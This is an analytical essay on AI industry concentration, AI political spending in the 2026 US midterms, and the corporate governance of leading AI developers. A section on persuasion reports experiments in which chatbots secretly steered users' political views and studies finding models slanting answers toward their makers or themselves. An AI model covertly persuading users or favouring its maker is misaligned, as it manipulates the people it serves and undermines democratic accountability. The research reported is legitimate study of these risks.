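Akimitsu compiled figures for most of the industry as of July 2026, using largely 2025 market data. The figures come mainly from the research firms TrendForce, Counterpoint Research and Synergy Research Group, and from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. The best-known figures for business use come from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025).

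| Part of the industry | Largest share | HHI | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 | Follows from ASML being the only maker |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | TrendForce |
| AI chips | One company, 86% | At least 7,396 | Industry analysts |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | One company, about 57% | 4,174 | Counterpoint Research |
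| Cloud computing | Top three companies, 63% | 1,410 | Synergy Research Group |
| Use of models through OpenRouter | One company, 19% | About 1,150 | OpenRouter |
| Use of models by US businesses | Anthropic, 40% | At least 2,770 | Tully and colleagues |

The two minimum scores come from squaring only the largest market shares. For AI chips, one company's 86% share gives a score of 7,396. For business use, the calculation uses Anthropic's 40%, OpenAI's 27% and Google's 21%.

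Companies that make chips and chipmaking equipment have far fewer rivals than companies that make models. This is a problem for Carvalho's account, because AI companies could themselves be victims of hold-up. OpenAI could design its own chips, as it has considered doing, but it would probably still depend on TSMC to make them and on ASML for the chipmaking machines. TSMC is in Taiwan and ASML is in the Netherlands, so foreign governments would have a say in any attempt to buy them.

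The two scores for models fall on opposite sides of the 1,800 threshold. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, and Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of their activity in July 2026. OpenRouter's figures leave out businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably make the market look more competitive than it is.

The three companies' shares in Tully and colleagues' figures add up to 88%, but the figures cover only businesses that connect their own software to a model. People often quote the total as though it described the whole AI market. It is also an estimate, based on a survey of about 500 American decision-makers. Menlo Ventures had an interest in the result because it has invested heavily in Anthropic, as TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) reports.

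Another venture capital firm, a16z, found a different leader. Its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* put OpenAI's share of business spending at about 56%, with Anthropic and Google gaining on it. That share alone gives an HHI above 3,100. The market is highly concentrated by either firm's figures.

Some of the companies also have ties that these scores don't reflect. The AI Now Institute noted in 2025 that Microsoft backed OpenAI and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. The HHI is calculated as if Google and Anthropic were ordinary rivals, even though Google gains when Anthropic does well.

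Frontier AI production is also concentrated by country. According to Akimitsu, the HHI for countries that produce frontier models rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first part of 2026, because nearly all the models came from the United States and China. A Brazilian company may have a dozen suppliers to choose from, but only two governments have authority over most of them. Either government could order all the suppliers in its territory to stop serving Brazil, even if the companies did not collude.

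None of these scores measures political power directly. A company may have a large market share because its product is better, and its customers may still be able to leave. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues) found no existing index that tracks how AI shifts power between groups. It proposes one that would cover where an organisation's power comes from, how it can use that power, over whom and how strongly. Until researchers build something like it, market shares are useful mainly for showing where customers have few alternatives.

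### Open models, new leaders and losses

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that the cost of computing has left five companies in control of the most important models, and that this kind of power will be "nearly impossible to reverse" once established. Later events suggest that control over models, at least, is less secure than the paper claims.

The strongest evidence is that the best open-weight models closely follow the best closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January 2026.

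Other estimates are larger. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared models on 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide. All of these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released.

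A gap of four months, or even ten, leaves little room for hold-up in ordinary business. An insurer can still process claims with last year's best model. The gap matters more in cyberwarfare or AI research, where a small advantage might decide the outcome. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain ground in repetitive automated tasks, while closed models may pull ahead where companies can train them on user feedback.

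Free models can still be expensive to run. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz. Storing them at one byte each takes 2.8 terabytes of memory, so most customers would have to rent computers from a cloud company. Developers could also stop publishing their models, though they couldn't take back copies people had already downloaded.

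Market leadership in AI has changed quickly. Tully and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that market dominance is rarely permanent, because new technologies tend to displace companies that once seemed unbeatable.

This is good evidence against a permanent monopoly but weaker evidence against oligarchy. By the same estimates, the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rose from 69% to 88% while the lead changed hands. Customers benefit when three companies compete, but the three may still want the same tax rules and exemptions. A company could also lose its lead after using it to obtain a law that protects the whole industry.

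AI companies could gain great power even while losing money. In 2025 the AI Now Institute reported that OpenAI had lost $5 billion and Anthropic $5.6 billion, and saw no profitable uses of AI, now or in the near future. But it underestimated demand. Tully and colleagues estimate that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, up from $11.5 billion in 2024, though higher sales don't guarantee a profit. They also report that AI developers had announced close to $1 trillion in infrastructure commitments.

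Companies with commitments on that scale depend heavily on their investors and customers, which limits their freedom. But the same commitments discourage new competitors and give the companies a strong reason to seek help from the state. The AI Now Institute thinks AI companies are already trying to reduce their risks through subsidies and public contracts. Losses could therefore lead to the partnership with government that Carvalho describes, with the companies as the weaker partner at first.

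### If AI becomes cheap

Carvalho takes seriously the possibility that no company will have a lasting advantage. He finished his paper days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at much lower cost. If AGI turns out to be equally cheap, small organisations could run it themselves and every country could have its own. The table applies his reasoning to each part of the chain.

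| Part of the chain | What happens if AI is cheap to build and run |
|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Unlikely for models, but possible for products built on them |
| Special treatment by governments | Still possible, because countries would still compete |
| Hold-up | Weak for models, but possible for products built on them |
| Refusing access or supplying worse AI | Mostly fails, because customers can run their own |
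| Governments' dependence on AI companies | Much weaker, because more companies and countries have strong AI |
| Less need for workers | Survives, and may come sooner because AI is cheaper |

Cheap models could shift profits to the companies that build products on them. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, investors expected equipment suppliers such as Cisco to profit most. Google, Facebook and Amazon did better by using that equipment to build services that people found hard to leave. Carvalho thinks AI products could follow the same path, and that a successful company could grow even faster because it could add AI agents instead of hiring people.

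That had not happened by 2025. Tully and colleagues estimate that start-ups earned 63% of revenue from AI applications that year, up from 36% the year before. In coding, the start-up Cursor took significant market share from Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, partly because it let customers use new models from any developer as soon as they appeared. But young markets are often competitive, and Google and Facebook also began as small companies that overtook larger ones.

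Governments could also make AI scarce again by law. Carvalho expects them to consider restricting powerful AI if terrorists or hostile states could use it to make weapons. Allowing only a few licensed companies to run the most capable models might be a sensible precaution, but it would also protect those companies from competition they had been unable to escape in the market.

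## How AI money and AI systems affect elections, laws and opinion

Whether governments restrain or protect AI companies depends partly on who influences lawmakers and voters. AI companies and their investors can spend money to influence both groups, as other rich industries have long done. The companies also control AI systems that people now consult about politics.

### Do rich people get the laws they want?

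The best-known American study of this question is a 2014 paper by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens had collected survey questions about 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002, estimated how many people at different incomes supported each one, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. Gilens and Page then compared the influence of middle-income people, people at the 90th income percentile and 43 interest groups.

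Gilens and Page found that the US government adopted about 18% of proposed policy changes when a fifth of affluent people supported them, and about 45% when four fifths did. They estimated influence at 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens. News outlets ran headlines saying that the rich ruled America.

Critics replied that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the cases where majorities of the two groups disagreed. According to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*, there were only 185 such cases. The rich got their way in 53% of them and the middle class in 47%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

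Enns (2026) makes the most detailed criticism in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. Gilens tried to separate the groups' influence by looking only at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns argues that this can make poorer people look powerless when they aren't. The invented figures below show how.

| Policy | Support among the rich | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
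|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 60% | 25% |
| D | 60% | 80% | 35% |

Policy B is more popular than policy A with both the rich and the poor, and it is more likely to pass. The same is true of D compared with C. But if a researcher pools all four policies, support among the rich still raises the chance of adoption, while support among the poor appears to make no difference. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

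The example also shows why the debate continues. A and C are equally popular with the rich, and C is three times as popular with the poor, yet C is less likely to pass. Enns found a similar pattern in the real data. In an exchange published as *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated …”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked him whether this wasn't close to what Gilens had already said. Enns doubts that the pattern shows an advantage for the affluent, because it includes policies that most affluent people opposed. In 1986, for example, 17% of them supported cutting Medicare by $700 million, compared with 6% of the poor.

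Enns concludes that these data can't show which income group politicians follow, because the views of middle-income and affluent people are too similar, with a correlation of 0.94. He also found that public opinion and the positions of business groups each helped predict policy, and that neither was clearly the stronger influence.

The more serious limitation for AI is that nobody in this dispute measured the influence of the very rich. Enns points out that a family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which two California schoolteachers could earn between them. The founders of AI companies are thousands of times richer. Gelman finds it hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise steeply between those levels, and Enns agrees, but neither has data to show this.

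Gilens and Page accepted that average citizens often get what they want, but thought this happened only because affluent people agreed with them. AI could make this less reliable. If it replaces accountants and lawyers as well as clerks, professionals at the 90th income percentile may have more in common with the middle class than with the owners of AI companies.

### Have elected governments ever controlled private economic power?

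Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that the problem lies in democratic constitutions, not only in campaign money. These constitutions give citizens equal votes but protect private property from those votes, so in his view a democracy that fails to hold economic power to account is working as designed. He quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who wrote that American voters were "powerless against owners". Veitch calls it "simply delusional" to expect such institutions to control AI companies.

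Democratic governments have limited the power of large businesses before. In 1911 the US government won a court case that split Standard Oil, which dominated the oil industry, into 34 companies. In 1935 Congress gave most private-sector workers a legal right to form unions, despite fierce opposition from employers. Britain's Labour government nationalized the coal mines and railways in the late 1940s.

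Veitch considers the objection that laws can change, as English law did when it stopped allowing men to rape their wives. He replies that changing the law to control economic power would mean giving up property rights and other foundations of capitalism. But Britain compensated the mine owners when it nationalised coal, and it remained a capitalist country. When the US broke up Standard Oil, the shareholders received shares in the new companies.

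Breaking up Standard Oil reduced its founder John D. Rockefeller's control over the oil industry but made him richer, because his shares in the successor companies rose in value. The reforms of that era followed years of pressure from organised workers, farmers and small businesses. If AI weakens workers' bargaining power, voters may find it harder to win similar reforms.

### Two networks of AI money

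AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the US midterm elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaigns, as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

Leading the Future, one of the two main AI super PAC networks, began in August 2025 and supports light regulation and one set of national rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports that the network and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April.

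Public First wants stronger safeguards and is more supportive of state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the non-profit at the network's centre, which had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Anthropic's money was for public education and could not be spent on elections, but that restriction matters less if the donation frees other donors' money for campaigning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the network.

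People who profit from AI paid for much of the campaigning on both sides. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta was also funding its own super PACs in Texas and California, and that Meta and Google were backing another.

Voters couldn't always tell who was trying to persuade them, or why. Neither Public First Action nor Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, discloses its donors. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement from Leading the Future's Republican arm that praised Chris Gober, a congressional candidate, as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment but not AI. Someone who voted for Gober because of the advertisement was not expressing a view on AI regulation, but Gober might still feel indebted to the industry.

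Super PACs received only part of the AI industry's political money. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counts more than $207 million from the industry to 851 candidates, parties and committees. It lists $42 million under President Trump's name and $23.8 million for Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency super PAC. Some investors have interests in both industries, so it is difficult to separate AI money from crypto money by donor and easier to separate it by the group that spent it.

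### The race in New York's 12th District

The two networks' biggest fight was over a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, lost the race. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, 42% of everything they spent on primaries.

Other counts are higher. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes more of the groups on Bores's side and reports $19 million spent for him and $8 million against him. By that count, Bores lost even though his side spent more than twice as much.

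Leading the Future should not be credited with the result, because the winner, Micah Lasher, was already the favourite and had $10 million of support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Like the candidate Leading the Future opposed, Lasher supported AI regulation, and he told both companies in his victory speech that he would not take direction from them.

It had more success with the law itself. Before signing the RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. Leading the Future supported the final law while still opposing Bores, who had wanted a stronger one. Hochul may have had other reasons, since the changes brought the law closer to California's. But companies can gain more from changing a few clauses in a law than from influencing a congressional race, and far fewer voters will notice.

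### What happened in November

Democrats won control of Congress. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a first count of twelve competitive races that had results by the morning after the election. Candidates backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of them. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

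Across the election, AI super PACs spent about $79 million and crypto super PACs about $170 million. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone, trying to defeat Sherrod Brown, who won.

The AI groups also lost the competitive general-election race on which they spent the most. Stan reports that two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican, for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 opposing a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost, and $960,000 supporting a Republican in an Alabama primary, which he won before losing in November.

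Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. He may be right about competitive elections, but AI groups hardly tried to win those in the autumn. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most had gone to primaries and safe seats.

### What election results can't show

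A super PAC can easily achieve a high success rate without influencing anyone. Suppose it supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 10 who each have a 50% chance. It can expect 43 of the 50 to win, or 86%, even if its advertisements have no effect. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), candidates backed by the super PAC Fairshake won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

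Losses are just as hard to interpret. Many of the candidates whom AI groups supported in close races were Republicans in a good year for Democrats, and they might have lost by more without the money. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare similar races with and without the spending, but the groups choose races because they differ from the others.

Supporting a sure winner can still be worthwhile, because the winner may answer the donor's calls. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive whom Rogelberg interviewed, thinks super PACs are also sending signals to other politicians. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to propose an AI bill, and no election result would reveal that decision. But the legislator would also have seen Bores's supporters spend even more, so the rival networks' spending may have partly cancelled out.

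Politicians fear a group's future spending less after it loses a race. White argues that Fairshake's power in Congress rested on its reputation for ending careers, and that Brown's victory damaged that reputation. Before that, the threat of spending seemed to work. Fairshake spent $200 million on the 2024 elections, and Congress then passed a law the crypto industry wanted on stablecoins, a kind of digital currency. But few voters cared about stablecoins, and an industry usually gets its way more easily when the public isn't paying attention.

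Disagreement among rich donors can also hide what they agree on. A reader commenting on Gelman's exchange with Enns suggested that the richest 1% disagree about many policies, but that a proposal rarely reaches the agenda unless some of them support it. The two AI networks fit this description fairly well. They disagree about how strictly to regulate AI companies, but neither would have been much help to a voter who wanted public ownership of those companies.

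### The fight over state laws

Leading the Future's main aim in Washington is pre-emption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's spending as an attempt to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads the group, denies that it opposes state laws and says it wants a consistent national framework.

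Companies have an obvious reason to prefer one set of rules to fifty. A small developer might not be able to afford lawyers in every state, and a strong federal law would also protect people in states that had passed no law. Pre-emption is much worse for the public if Congress overrides state laws and puts little in their place. A federal law can also set either a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so.

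When states can pass their own AI laws, the public has more chances to get a strict one. If each of 50 states had a 5% chance of passing a strict AI law, and they decided independently, there would be a 92% chance that at least one did. A company that serves the whole country might then follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. A federal ceiling would bar states from setting stricter rules than Congress does, so the industry could block strict state laws with a single win in Congress.

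Congress has not overridden state AI laws so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. Republicans have tried again since, and their leader in the House, Steve Scalise, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a Democrat, said that members of both parties disliked "preempting with nothing". Brad Carson, who runs Public First Action, would accept pre-emption as part of a comprehensive federal law, so his network and its rival may be closer to a compromise than their advertising suggests.

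The White House has pressured state legislators directly. In early 2026, it pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Fiefia campaigned against "tech oligarch money" and won his state Senate race. His win did not make the bill law.

### Local votes on data centres

Voters were most united in opposing data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI needs. They voted against them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres also helped Democrats win important races.

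That doesn't mean most people voted on AI. When the research firm Blue Rose asked more than 6,000 people about 39 political issues earlier in the year, AI had risen faster than any other issue but ranked only 29th. It is much easier to vote on a nearby data center that may raise electricity bills than on the rules for training a model.

These ballots give voters a formal check on companies, which need land and permission before they can build. But if a town refuses, the company may build the data centre in another town. The ballots also don't give voters a say in what the computers do. A company could offer lower bills or new jobs in exchange for permission to build, without becoming more accountable for its AI.

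### How well AI persuades people

AI companies could also influence politics without spending anything on elections, by making their systems argue for the policies they want. Experiments show that AI can change people's political opinions, at least when they set out to discuss politics with it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade almost 77,000 people in Britain across 707 political issues. Participants gave their opinion before and after talking to a model. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to each person helped much less. More than a third of the change in opinion remained a month later.

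The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The most persuasive versions also tended to make more false claims. Fact-checkers can look for these, but a person in a private conversation is unlikely to check dozens of claims before believing some of them.

Unlike people in an experiment, most AI users haven't agreed to discuss politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested something closer to what a company might do. For eight weeks, chatbots secretly tried to steer their users' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The researchers chose this subject partly because it could come up naturally in many conversations.

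The secret persuasion had little effect. It moved people's opinions by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one person in twenty moving by one point and everyone else not changing. The researchers also ran the usual kind of experiment, in which 1,406 people had one open conversation with an AI system that argued against their opinion. These conversations moved people by an average of 0.49 points, or 0.36 standard deviations, ten times the effect of the secret campaign.

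This should ease worries about hidden manipulation, but it doesn't eliminate the danger. Eight weeks is short compared with the years people may spend using one company's system. A small effect can also decide a close election. If a system used by every voter persuaded 0.5% of them to switch from one of two candidates to the other, the margin would move by one percentage point. But people hold opinions about candidates more firmly than opinions about a basic income, and voters who use competing systems might hear opposing arguments.

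An open campaign would be more effective, but it would require people to start the conversation. Voters do this when they ask an AI system whether to support a law on AI companies. The company behind the system would then only need to slant its answer, without adding anything to unrelated chats.

### Do models favour their makers?

Some AI models slightly favour the companies that made them. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested how models respond to news of corporate controversies. A model would score 1 if it were entirely favourable to its own maker and entirely unfavourable to other companies, 0 if it treated them alike, and −1 if it were entirely unfavourable to its own maker and entirely favourable to the others. The models made by Elon Musk's company xAI scored 0.15.

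*Value Leakage* (2026) looked for a subtler bias. It gave models a social media post and asked how likely language models were to lead to AGI by 2035. The post sometimes tagged an AI company, which should not have affected the answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the post tagged Anthropic than when it tagged other companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google.

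Models may favour their makers because they favour whatever they associate with themselves. Google's result would be very strange if every company were training its models to promote the company. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models that they were a different company's model, and the models began to prefer that company. The effect appeared even when the researchers invented both the model and its maker. A bias like this can arise without anyone intending it, and a company might not know that its model has it.

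These tests measured attitudes towards companies, not advice on how to regulate them. The advice matters more for democratic accountability. A model could describe its maker's scandals fairly and still give weak arguments for a law that would cost its maker money. Outside researchers could test this by asking several companies' models about the same bill, provided that the models respond to them as they would to ordinary users. They would have to keep repeating the test, because a company can change its model's instructions overnight.

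## Whom the leading AI companies answer to now

Voters have few direct ways to restrain the people who run AI companies, so it matters a lot who can restrain them from inside. Shareholders normally elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him. At the five main American developers, however, ordinary shareholders have very little say.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who could dismiss the chief executive |
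|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of the seven. The founders' special share normally decides the other three | The board, where the trust's directors have a majority |
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation | The board or, by replacing it, the foundation |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who have just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet | The board or, by replacing it, Page and Brin |
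| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody for long, because he could replace the board |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through its parent company, SpaceX | Nobody for long, for the same reason |

### Founders who outvote everyone else

Google, Meta and SpaceX give their founders shares with extra votes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder can outvote all the other shareholders combined with just over 9% of the shares. Cory Weinberg, a reporter at The Information, notes that Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares.

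Meta's shareholders could question the company about children's safety and judge its conduct, but they could not impose consequences. According to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), activist shareholders tried for years to raise the issue at annual meetings, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the same subject.

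The founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would give it some independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind's head still answers to Alphabet's chief executive, who answers to a board that Page and Brin can replace.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, the company says its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

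Public benefit corporation status lets directors give up profit for the public's sake, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the two. Someone who was harmed by a decision about Claude but owned no shares could not bring this kind of case. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $83 that investors paid in November 2026, about 24,100 Anthropic shares would be enough. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

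Anthropic's more unusual safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. The trust has seats for five trustees, who hold no shares in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

According to the company's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They give advice and choose directors, who supervise the executives. They also receive advance notice of some major decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, so they could ask the directors they chose to block such a decision.

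This is accountability in Bovens's terms, because the trustees get information, can judge the executives and can replace the directors who keep the executives in office. But nobody outside the company chose the trustees to act for the public, and the public can't remove them.

It also works only if the trust fills its board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes a vacancy that opened in May and was still open in early October. The vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally broke ties, so the resignation moved the deciding vote from the trust to the man it was supposed to supervise. He would not have had that vote where he had a conflict of interest, such as over his own dismissal.

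### Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's seven founders jointly control one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. The share pays no dividends, and issuing more stock can't dilute it. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion ordinary shares for about $93.5 billion in its November offering (Anthropic, 2026). The company had warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

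The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of these shares. If they all do, they will together own about 2% of Anthropic and still have a majority of the votes.

A majority of the founders decides how to vote Anthropic's special share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares. Because no founder can use the special share alone, Anthropic is less dependent on one person than Meta or SpaceX is.

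A founder loses their say by dying, leaving the company or selling too many shares, and the others can remove a founder for misconduct or another serious "cause". The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, fewer founders are needed for a majority as others leave. With three left, two could direct 50.1% of the votes in one of the world's most valuable companies.

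After that, ordinary shareholders would still not gain control quickly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board's three groups would serve staggered three-year terms, so replacing most of the board would take at least two annual elections. The trust would also keep choosing a majority of the board.

It is harder to establish what happens if the trust and the founders disagree. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post written before the share filing, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust under rules Anthropic had not published. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees, who have a special class of voting share, agree.

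There is good reason for some power of this kind, since five trustees who chose their own successors and whom nobody could overrule would themselves be a small oligarchy. But employees are an odd choice to decide between the founders and the public interest, because they work for the founders and many own stock.

### How OpenAI's staff overruled its board

OpenAI tested a structure like this one in November 2023. A non-profit board then controlled the company and had a duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do this, and investors had no vote.

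Investors and employees had other ways to resist. Microsoft, which had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to join him there. Many also stood to lose money, because OpenAI had been about to let them sell shares at an $86 billion valuation. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

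Informal pressure from OpenAI's workers overrode the board's formal power to dismiss the chief executive, which no other body had. People who worry about automation usually imagine workers restraining their leaders, not protecting them. If AI did most of the research, a board could remove a chief executive without fearing a walkout, but the chief executive would also have much less reason to listen to his staff.

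The directors weakened their position by explaining so little that nobody outside could judge whether they were right. In 2026, the trial of Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI brought out an account that the board had failed to give when it acted. Fortune (2026) reports that former directors testified that Altman had misled them.

The same article describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School about companies that appoint guardians who can override investors to protect a mission. They count only three: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and left an independent board in charge of its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements. Unilever then sold the Israeli business, over that board's objections, to a local firm that kept selling in the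 settlements. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI the guardians lost to people who controlled money or staff.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Microsoft received about 27%.

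OpenAI could not easily do this without the attorneys general of Delaware, where it has its legal home, and California, where it operates. Their job includes making sure that charities use their assets for their stated purposes. Delaware's Kathy Jennings published a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. OpenAI's undertakings included these:

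- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it.
- The committee's chair may attend meetings of the company's board but may not be a member of it.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

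This gives OpenAI a link to voters that Anthropic's trust lacks. The people of Delaware and California elect their attorneys general, who can demand information from a charity and take it to court. But the link is weak, because an attorney general enforces a charity's mission, and OpenAI's is so broad that many different decisions could fit it. People in the other 48 states and in other countries also have no vote for either official.

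The foundation is also a weak supervisor of the company if the two have the same directors. Nearly all the directors sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, and OpenAI promised only that at least two would sit solely on the foundation's board within a year. Fried argues that the conversion didn't solve the underlying problem.

### The case for ignoring shareholders

Anthropic and OpenAI both designed their corporate structures partly to resist pressure for profit. An investor who wanted faster growth might have objected when Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, or when it decided not to build image and video generators to save computing power for other work. Directors who fear that shareholders will replace them might give in to such objections. If competition is already pushing companies to take risks, it makes sense to remove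 another source of pressure.

Insulated companies don't seem to suffer financially. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The difference may arise because founders of very promising companies can demand more control. High returns are also not evidence that the public benefited.

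The objection to insulating executives from shareholders is that it removes one group they answer to without making them answer to the public instead. Shareholders mostly care about money, but they have legal rights to information and can sue. They also sometimes raise public concerns, as Meta's did about children. Zuckerberg's votes protected him from those shareholders just as well as Anthropic's special share would protect its founders from greedy ones. Insulation makes a company's conduct depend more on its leaders' values.

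Fan and Nguyen, two law professors who compared OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose a law requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. Anthropic already has one, with two members. The law would stop companies from abolishing these committees, but the members would still answer to whoever elected them.

### Safety rules that companies can rewrite

The companies have also published rules about when a model is too dangerous to develop or release. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to do this alone. Mowshowitz read the share filing that October and concluded that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement.

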